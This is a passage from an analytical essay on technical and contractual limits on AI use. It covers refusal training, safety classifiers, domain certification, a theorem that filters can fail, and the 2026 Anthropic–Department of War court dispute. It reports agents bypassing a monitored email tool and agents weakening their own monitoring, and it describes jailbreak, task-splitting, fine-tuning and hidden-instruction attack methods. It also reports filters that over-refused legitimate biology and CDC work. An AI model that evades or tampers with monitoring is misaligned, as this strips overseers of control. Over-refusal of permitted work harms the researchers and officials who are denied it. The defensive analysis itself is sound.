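
Free text inside a tool call is also hard to check. A program can compare the recipient of a letter with a register, but the body of the letter could contain almost anything. Abaev and colleagues found that learned patterns could not reliably distinguish harmless text from malicious instructions. Millstone and colleagues promise that a field they remove will be absent from the reply, but they call their search for sensitive passages within a text "best effort". The hospital can therefore rely on the boundary to withhold the diagnosis field, but it can rely on it less to find every mention of the diagnosis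 in a doctor's notes.

Agents that write code create a larger gap. A call to run a script looks like a single action, but the script might read 400 records and send them somewhere. Kaptein and colleagues also describe an agent that bypasses the organisation's monitored email tool by writing its own function for sending email. The hospital could run such scripts in a closed environment that submits each file access and network connection to the boundary as a separate call. It could also keep the passwords for the records system behind the boundary, as Millstone and colleagues do, so that a script that reaches the system by another route cannot log in.

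The boundary itself can contain errors. Each connected system needs a translator to turn calls into terms that the policy covers, and the boundary may not control an action or field that the translator omits. The boundary also depends on the systems behind it. In 116 of Millstone and colleagues' trials, their simulated database mishandled a search that the boundary had narrowed, and in 65 of those it searched more widely than it should have. Leaving out these trials hardly changed the overall result.

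Finally, these designs assume that the agent cannot change the boundary. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents would not plan ways around the controls on them, though they called the assumption fragile. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which violates the requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. An agent that can edit the hospital's policy files, restart the checking program or delete its logs poses the same problem as the administrator who can switch off a check. The hospital therefore has to withhold those permissions even from an agent it uses to maintain its computers.

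## Restrictions trained into a model or applied by filters

A check at the tool boundary does little to control the text that a model writes to its user. To limit that text, a developer can train the model to refuse some requests, and whoever runs the model can add filters.

### Refusals and filters

To train refusals, a developer collects prompts with good and bad responses and adjusts the model's weights to make the good responses more likely. If the good response to a request for a fraudulent email is "I can't help with that", the model learns to refuse this request and similar ones. But training only makes refusals more likely, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that refusal training often changes mainly the first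 few words of a response, and that one common training method leaves the unwanted knowledge in place.

A trained model can take context into account, but often its only evidence of that context is what the user says. A marketing employee can type "I am this patient's doctor" as easily as "treatment" in a purpose field. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5.

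A filter can stop a response whatever the model was inclined to do. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older version checked prompts and responses separately, so attackers could get responses through in a disguise that made sense only next to the prompt. The new version judges both together, in two stages:

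1. A "linear probe" reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes, and turns a weighted sum of them into a score. This costs almost nothing because the model has already computed the numbers.
2. If the score is high, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a small language model also judges the exchange. The system combines the two scores and blocks the response if the result is too high.

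Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. A hospital could build one for an open-weight model on its own servers, but not for a model it reaches through an API.

### Errors in both directions

A stricter threshold makes a filter miss fewer attacks but refuse more harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to extract answers to eight dangerous questions from models behind successive versions of a filter. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

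| Filter | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Prompts and responses checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Too few attacks succeeded against the last three versions to show which is most robust. The figures also depend on who is attacking. Experts working outside this test found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the version with two language models, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In another test, the probe alone missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain harmful information when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

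A low refusal rate across all traffic can hide a very high one in a particular field. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that at launch a filter blocked almost all biology queries, which a less capable model answered instead. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which reduced these substitutions by about 85% in its tests. Doctors and students could then use Fable 5 for many more questions, but it could not support professional biology research because the filter still blocked queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

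Published figures on missed attacks mostly cover techniques that testers already knew or could devise in a limited time. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter for Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information from Fable 5.1 for only two of 200 harmful or dual-use cybersecurity questions. Anthropic still does not expect its filters to be perfectly robust. External testers of Fable 5.1 also showed that people can sometimes split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless.

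A filter also works only when it is switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The filters therefore failed the first requirement for a reference monitor, that it is always invoked, even though Anthropic held the weights and ran the servers.

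### A guarantee that a model stays on topic

Filters for dangerous content try to recognise a few forbidden subjects. A hospital that needs a model only for discharge letters could instead block everything else. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this approach with a mathematical guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, including future jailbreaks.

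Let L(y | x) be the probability that a model answers the prompt x with exactly the text y. The model has an "atomic certificate" for y if

L(y | x) ≤ ε(y) for every prompt x

where ε(y) is a fixed limit for that text. It has a "domain certificate" if one limit ε holds for every text in a set F of forbidden responses. Nobody can list every off-topic text, so in practice Emde and colleagues check the limit on a finite sample.

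Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model, G, trained only on texts from the permitted domain. The guide never receives the prompt, so a jailbreak cannot influence it directly. The system then works as follows:

1. The main model writes a response y to the prompt x.
2. The system calculates how probable y is under each model. It releases y only if

   log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

   where N is the length of y in tokens (words or parts of words) and k is a threshold that the operator chooses.
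3. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T attempts in total, after which the system declines to answer.

If M is the whole system, the guarantee is

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The proof is short. The system can release y only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the probability that a single attempt produces and releases y is also at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Making T attempts multiplies the probability by at most T. The limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so it is the same for all prompts.

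Suppose k is 3, the system makes one attempt, and the guide gives every token of an off-topic text a probability of 0.01. For a text of 50 tokens, the limit is (2³ × 0.01)⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁵. For an off-topic answer of three tokens, the limit is much weaker, about 1 in 2,000. If the guide gives each token of a typical discharge letter a probability of 0.2, the formula gives a number above 1, so it places no limit on the letter.

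Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions. The main model had about 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. The off-topic texts were questions and answers on subjects such as geography. A question counts toward the score below only if the main model answered it correctly and the system would have released that answer.

| Limit for each sampled off-topic text | Score |
|---|---|
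| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

At the limit of 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly rejected about 15% of the on-topic texts.

The guarantee is limited because it applies to each text separately. If there were a billion off-topic texts, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the system could go off topic in one response out of ten. Emde and colleagues explain that the total probability of all forbidden texts is intractable to calculate.

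Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would restrict only the topic. In Emde and colleagues' example, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax reports but bad advice on how often to shower. The guide would rate the answer the same in both cases because it never receives the question. It would also rate an honest recommendation of the hospital's physiotherapy clinic the same as an identically worded one written for the marketing office. VALID could stop the application from writing a newsletter, which does not resemble a discharge letter, but not from including an advertisement in text that resembles one.

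The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a doctor still has to check that the letter gives the right instructions. To use VALID, the hospital needs the main model's probabilities for each response. The hospital can calculate these if it runs the model itself, but a hosted service may not supply them.

### The same request from two users

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) attributes the refusals to the CDC's use of the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for government. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The court found nothing in the record indicating that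 the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently.

The CDC's work includes subjects that a developer has good reason to refuse to help strangers with. Security researchers call these subjects dual-use, because the same knowledge can serve beneficial or harmful purposes. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack send identical prompts, a filter that receives only the text has to allow both or block both.

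Anthropic chose to block both for the general public, because one successful misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, to leave a safety margin. That choice is reasonable for pathogens but would make little sense for the physiotherapy letters, where one disguised advertisement does little harm and many patients need the advice.

Developers can enforce restrictions better by using information that is not in the prompt, such as who the user is. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and Anthropic offers it only to users it has vetted. This arrangement can help a recognised public health agency.

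A filter can also rely on a visible feature of a request that tends to indicate its purpose. Fable 5.1's filters let anyone use the model to look for security flaws in source code, the form programmers write. They block the same search in compiled programs, the form customers receive, because attackers often have only that form. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs, but the filters block them too.

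### A theorem about filtering

Better engineering can reduce a filter's errors, but Ball and colleagues prove that in some settings no efficient filter works. Their main theorem covers a filter that screens prompts to an untrusted model. The filter's designers can send the model test prompts but cannot inspect its weights. The filter must run significantly faster than the model and accept ordinary harmless prompts, which are very numerous.

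Under these conditions, for any source of ordinary prompts, there exist a model and a source of malicious prompts such that the malicious prompts cause the model to produce harmful outputs and the filter cannot distinguish them from the ordinary ones.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time to solve but that its creator can set quickly. The version in the proof asks for

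r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p · q

Here p and q are large secret prime numbers, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The proof assumes that a solver who doesn't know p and q needs about t squarings, done one after another, so adding computers does not help. Someone who knows p and q can take a shortcut. In the proof, the solution unlocks an instruction encrypted within the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. Unlike the filter, the model has enough time to solve the puzzle.

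The theorem depends on this unproven assumption about repeated squaring. No fast method for ordinary computers is publicly known, but a sufficiently large quantum computer would break the assumption. Ball and colleagues point to newer time-lock puzzles based on "learning with errors", a mathematical problem that cryptographers hope is hard for quantum computers too.

They also prove related results under different conditions:

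| What the filter checks | Additional setting | How powerful the filter may be | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None | Significantly faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | Malicious users share a secret key with the model | Any efficient program | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Prompts | The model has a public key that anyone can use | Any efficient program | Public-key encryption |
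| Prompts and outputs | Harm is itself hard to recognise | Any efficient program, even one that runs longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

Each of the four results shows only that there is some model for which filtering fails. The model in the main proof searches its prompts for puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. The theorem is a good reason not to promise that an outside filter will make an unknown model safe. It gives much less reason to expect filtering to fail for a model whose developer did not build in such behaviour and whose training did not produce it.

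The main theorem does not rule out a prompt filter as powerful as the model, and none of the results covers filters that read the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does. The theorem also would not apply to an application that accepted only a few fixed inputs, such as boxes to tick, because it assumes that harmless prompts are highly varied. Fixed inputs would not be enough for the discharge letters, because the prompt includes the patient's record, which is free text. Imperfect filters can still make misuse slower and more expensive.

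The theorem concerns malicious instructions that are in the prompt, where a filter with enough time could find them. Purpose limitation raises a different difficulty, because the user's purpose may not be in the prompt at all. If a doctor requests a physiotherapy letter without giving the reason, more computing power would not help a filter find it.

### When the user holds the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals and can leave out its filters, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as trivial to disable.

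Hosted models can have the same weakness if customers may fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken a model's refusals with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. It concludes that restricting the release of weights leaves the more fundamental vulnerability in place. The criticism is fair for hosted fine-tuning, but a host can screen the training examples, test the resulting model and close the account. A developer can do none of these once someone has downloaded the weights.

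Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. One approach applies unlearning to dangerous knowledge instead of personal data, but the results have been weak so far. Tse and colleagues report that attackers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the best methods designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights).

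Leaving the knowledge out of the original training data works better than adding safeguards later. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a 2025 experiment in which filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities later, compared with safeguards added after the main training. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This resistance may deter a casual user, but not someone with a modest budget and suitable training data.

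Before releasing a model, developers can attack it themselves to test what an attacker would gain. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that the versions it had fine-tuned for misuse did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such a test is more informative than counting training steps because it measures what the altered model can do. *Open Technical Problems* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

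Even successful removal of knowledge from a model may not last, because a capable model can use information it was never trained on. Tse and colleagues note that users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Users would have to obtain that knowledge elsewhere, which is still an obstacle if it is hard to find.

Removing a capability also removes it for permitted purposes. A model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses is less useful to an attacker, but also to the CDC and to a doctor treating an infected patient. A developer may accept that loss for a narrow and very dangerous subject. Developers could not enforce the hospital's marketing rule by removing a subject, because writing an advertisement for physiotherapy after knee surgery takes the same medical knowledge and writing ability as writing a good discharge letter.

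## The 2026 dispute over military limits on AI models

In 2026, two American courts considered how much control an AI developer keeps over a model after delivering it. The customer was the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, through platforms that other companies ran.

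Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

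On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950s emergency law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other before a federal appeals court in Washington.

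### A limit that only a contract enforced

On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The court recorded as undisputed that the usage policy for the Department was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the Department used the model. The promise to follow the policy reached Anthropic partly through the companies that ran the platforms, which had agreed to it.

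The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block a response or change the model's behaviour.

Suppose an officer had asked Claude Gov to identify which of 5,000 Americans had attended a protest. The monitor might have given the prompt a high score, but the model would still have received the prompt, because the monitor was like a decision point with no enforcement point. Anthropic would not have known. If officials could read the scores, they could have investigated afterwards, but then the customer would have been checking itself. A hospital that runs a model in its own closed network is in the same position as the Department was.

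The government first justified the designation by claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. It later abandoned most of that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model (one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect).

A developer without access to logs can learn about a breach mainly by being told or by asking, and asking contributed to the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode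 was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to any particular operation. Michael nevertheless concluded that Anthropic might make its software stop working.

### The agreement that OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

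OpenAI argued that it could enforce its limits better. It contrasted its approach with that of other developers, which had reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The California court's findings about Claude Gov fit that description. OpenAI listed four protections:

- The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI does not install it on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone.
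- OpenAI runs its own safeguards, including filters that it can update, and keeps full discretion over them.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the Department.
- The contract restricts certain uses, and OpenAI can terminate it after a breach.

The contract also allows the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the kind of clause Anthropic had rejected. The limits are exceptions to that permission or descriptions of what the law already requires. On 2 March, after talks with the Department, OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance.

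A machine could check some part of each published limit, but for most of them the deciding fact lies elsewhere:

| Limit | What a machine could check | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| No installation on edge devices | Where the model runs | Whether a weapon acts on answers sent from the cloud |
| No service to Department intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a new agreement | Which agency an account belongs to | Whether another office passes on the results |
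| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Whether the model can call a tool that controls a weapon | Whether the rules require human control in this case, and whether a person really exercises it |
| No high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval | Whether somebody recorded an approval | Whether the official considered the case or merely clicked |
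| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Names, addresses and the number of searches | Whether the people are Americans, and whether anyone meant to monitor them |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | Which office sent the request, and its wording | Whether a legal exception applies |

#### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI was confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons under the agreement, reasoning that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on an edge device. The cloud-only design stops the Department from putting the model on a drone that operates without a connection. But a connected drone could send pictures to a data centre and act on the replies. Delays and jamming would make this a poor design for many weapons, though perhaps not for a slow aircraft watching a road. The Department could also have the model write targeting software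 in the cloud, and install only that software on the drone.

A filter would have trouble recognising either use. If someone submits forty aerial photographs and asks which ones show missile launchers, the request looks the same whether a commander will study the answer or a program will use it to fire. A check at the tool boundary would work better if the model had to call a tool to launch a weapon, because the system could refuse to connect that tool. It would not help if the model only returned coordinates and another program launched the weapon.

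The contract does not cover every case either, because it bans the independent direction of autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires it, the clause forbids nothing. The Department also writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. In the wording OpenAI published, one Department directive on autonomous weapons is dated 25 January 2023, but the phrase "Department policy" in the ban has no date, which leaves room for argument if the policy changes.

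#### Surveillance

The first published version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws. That wording added little to those laws. The March addition is stronger because it prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources, which might otherwise have counted as a lawful purpose.

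Yet the new clause forbids only *intentional* domestic surveillance. A filter could flag a request to profile 10,000 people with American addresses, but they might be the Department's own employees, due for security clearance reviews. An analyst investigating a foreign suspect may unintentionally collect messages from many Americans. The filter also could not tell that a table of phone locations came from a data broker unless the table carried a label, as it would under a sticky policy.

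The NSA exclusion is the easiest surveillance limit to enforce because it is a deployment restriction. OpenAI could refuse to open accounts for the agency.

#### Filters, staff and termination

The largest technical difference between the two arrangements is that OpenAI controls its filters. If it learns of a new form of misuse, it can change a filter without waiting for the customer to install a new model. OpenAI therefore has a way to enforce limits while the model is in use, which Anthropic did not have.

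That does not justify OpenAI's broader claim that the design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. A filter can detect a forbidden request that is recognisable from its text, but it cannot verify that a use is lawful or that a person reviewed a target before a strike.

Cleared staff could supply some of the missing context, since an engineer who works beside a military unit may know what a project is for. OpenAI describes these employees as "in the loop", but its announcement does not specify whether they read requests and can stop them, or only help officers use the system.

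Termination follows a breach and depends on someone finding it first. It should be more effective for a hosted service than for a delivered model, because a developer that runs the servers can also stop serving the model. OpenAI therefore has better means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic had, but its contract starts by permitting much more.

### "Manipulation" without a bad motive

On 25 September 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an agency exclude a supplier if that is necessary to protect national security and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

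Under this law, a supplier's product poses a supply chain risk if someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" its design, operation or another stage of its life in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function or use. Whether Anthropic fits this definition depends mostly on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny".

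Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude that stop the model from performing certain tasks.
2. More than once, these restrictions stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. (The government's briefs in California had relied on the CDC's refused prompts.)
3. To "manipulate" is to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow it. Neither word implies a bad motive.
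4. Training a model to decline tasks therefore fits the definition, however good the reasons for it.
5. The disagreement over the operation abroad left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed, so the risk was real.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the dictionary meanings in the third step. In the majority's summary, the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

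Anthropic had answered that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Department could avoid new restrictions by keeping an old version, but it would fall behind.

This is consistent with the facts recorded in California. Anthropic could not stop a copy of Claude that the Department was already running, but it could influence, imprecisely, what the next version would refuse. A version trained to refuse requests that resemble target selection would probably also refuse some military exercises, while officers could disguise real requests. Anthropic also could not use training to block an operation that it learned about on the morning the operation began. But an imprecise restriction may be worse for the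 Department than a precise one, because nobody can predict exactly when the model will refuse.

The comparison with OpenAI shows a problem with the majority's reasoning. OpenAI told the public that it would not give the Department models without safety training and that it would run its own filters. Its models can also decline lawful tasks. If trained refusals are the risk, OpenAI's service carries the same risk, and it has filters as well. Anthropic differed in refusing to sign a contract term. Signing it would have given the Department a legal right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but it would not have changed the refusals trained into Claude.

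### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law covers subversive acts carried out by deception. Bot Mutiny quotes her conclusion that Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote contradict Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which reports that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition.

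The text offers some support to each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But if "manipulate" means only "skilfully control", then every manufacturer manipulates its products, and any product with a built-in limit "denies" some function. The definition would then cover a photocopier that blocks the copying of banknotes. An agency would still have to show that excluding such a product was necessary for national security, but the majority deferred heavily to the Department on that question.

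Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to other threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects, describing the law as protection against malicious foreign espionage.

A test of visible conduct is easier to apply than a test of motive, but it covers more people, as with the hospital's marketing rule. Under the majority's reading, the Department does not have to prove bad intent, so an openly stated safety limit counts the same as a hidden one.

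### How two opposite rulings can both stand

The California case concerned a different statute, section 3252, as well as the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The California court found that Anthropic did not meet that statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with this conclusion, because section 3252 defines the risk more narrowly than the 2018 law. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under the 2018 law, so the California court could not lift Anthropic's exclusion under that law.

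The designation under section 3252 is no longer in force, but the exclusion under the 2018 law still is. MeriTalk explained in April, when only the exclusion was in force, that it blocks the Department's contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The exclusion does not cover business unrelated to the military, unlike the broader ban that the California court held unlawful.

The courts considered different statutes, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. It pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that the Department kept negotiating with it immediately afterwards.

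The D.C. Circuit found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the court's reasoning, which is based on the order of events. Anthropic campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, yet the Department included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The talks continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Department excluded Anthropic only after the company rejected the contract term.

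This chronology is good evidence that the refusal set off the exclusion. It is less useful for explaining the measures that only the California court reviewed. An agency that cannot get the terms it wants has an obvious reason to stop buying a product, but that is not a reason to forbid its contractors to use the product in civilian work.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. The California court held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting. The majority in Washington accepted that the Department could act first because the matter was urgent. It also considered any error harmless, since Anthropic later received the government's reasons and responded to them but did not change Hegseth's mind.

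On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the original judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

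Even if Anthropic won completely, the Department would not have to respect the two limits. The California court, which ruled in the company's favour, stressed that the Department is free to choose its AI supplier. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help move the Department's work off Claude.

### The legal risk of building in a limit

While the September ruling stands, a company that sells to the US government takes a legal risk by making its limits enforceable. According to Henderson, the majority's test covers a supplier that is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the Department considers unreasonable. A supplier that is willing but unable, such as the developer of an open-weight model with a restrictive licence, has no means of denying the Department a function, but its limits are also the easiest to ignore.

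A hosted service is at the other extreme. Its developer can tighten a filter overnight and deny a function that worked the day before, which fits the majority's definition at least as well as training does. OpenAI's design therefore protects better against misuse by the Department but, on this reading, also makes it easier for the Department to exclude the company, though the Department's consent protects it for now. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

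The risk can extend to companies that never negotiated with the Department. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping may be simpler for a contractor than proving which of its systems contribute to defence work.

The Department has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), who supported the Department before the D.C. Circuit, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that may refuse a task partway through, and a company may interpret "mass surveillance" differently from the government's lawyers. Many people would also prefer elected legislators to decide which weapons an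 army may use.

That argument justifies choosing another supplier, or requiring tests and a written account of what the model will refuse. It is a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a security threat, particularly when the supplier announced its limits in advance. The Department could plan around a published list of refusals. Publishing the list would also help keep the developer outside the law's scope under Henderson's reading, but under the majority's reading, a refusal counts as denial of a function even if the developer disclosed it.

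## Legal objections to enforcing rules by code

When only a contract limits the use of a model, the developer may never learn of a breach, as with Anthropic's limits on the Department of War. One remedy is to build the limit into the system. Legal scholars have debated this remedy since the 1990s, under names such as "techno-regulation" and "technological management". These names all cover code-as-rule, which means designing a system so that people cannot break a rule, instead of punishing them for breaking it.

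### The case for building rules into systems

A speed bump slows drivers who would ignore a speed limit. In 1999, the American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that software constrains people online much as physical structures do elsewhere, and summed this up as "code is law". A year earlier, Joel Reidenberg had published a similar argument about making information policy through technology.

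Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, agrees that software regulates behaviour but considers it a separate kind of regulation, with three features. It is automated, because a program decides without a person. It is immediate, because it prevents an act rather than penalising it afterwards. It is plastic, because programmers can build almost any system they can describe precisely. A speed bump is also automated and immediate, but it can express only one very simple rule.

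Immediate enforcement matters a great deal for medical records. If a patient's diagnosis reaches a hospital's marketing office, a court can order the hospital to compensate the patient, but the office's staff will still know the diagnosis.

European law requires organisations to build some data protection rules into their systems. Article 25 of the GDPR, on "data protection by design", obliges them to use technical and organisational measures to carry out the regulation's principles, including purpose limitation. The duty varies with the cost of the measures and the risk to the people concerned. *Privacy engineering and the techno-regulatory imaginary* (Rommetveit and van Dijk, 2022) describes the profession that has emerged to put this approach into practice.

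The article does not specify which measures organisations must take. Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* traces the idea to engineers who worked on anonymous communication and untraceable payments in the 1980s. It also cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who finds the article's wording so vague as to be meaningless. A hospital could therefore comply by using a much weaker system than those security researchers have designed.

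Hahn and Alva (2026) argue in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* that AI agents strengthen the case for technical limits. In an ordinary privacy programme, the purpose limitation is often one sentence in a notice, such as "we use data to provide and improve services". An agent chooses which data to fetch and what to do next, so a purpose such as "assist the user" could permit nearly anything. They want organisations to control which tools an agent can call, which datasets and memories it can use, whether data can move between contexts, and when the user must confirm an action.

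For the hospital's drafting agent, this might mean giving it one record at a time and no search tool, and requiring a doctor to sign each letter before it is sent. These deployment restrictions would prevent many uses of records for marketing, but a letter recommending the hospital's own physiotherapy could still meet all of them. The essay makes a good case for adding technical limits to a contract, but a weaker one for replacing the purpose rule with them.

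### Translating a legal rule into a program

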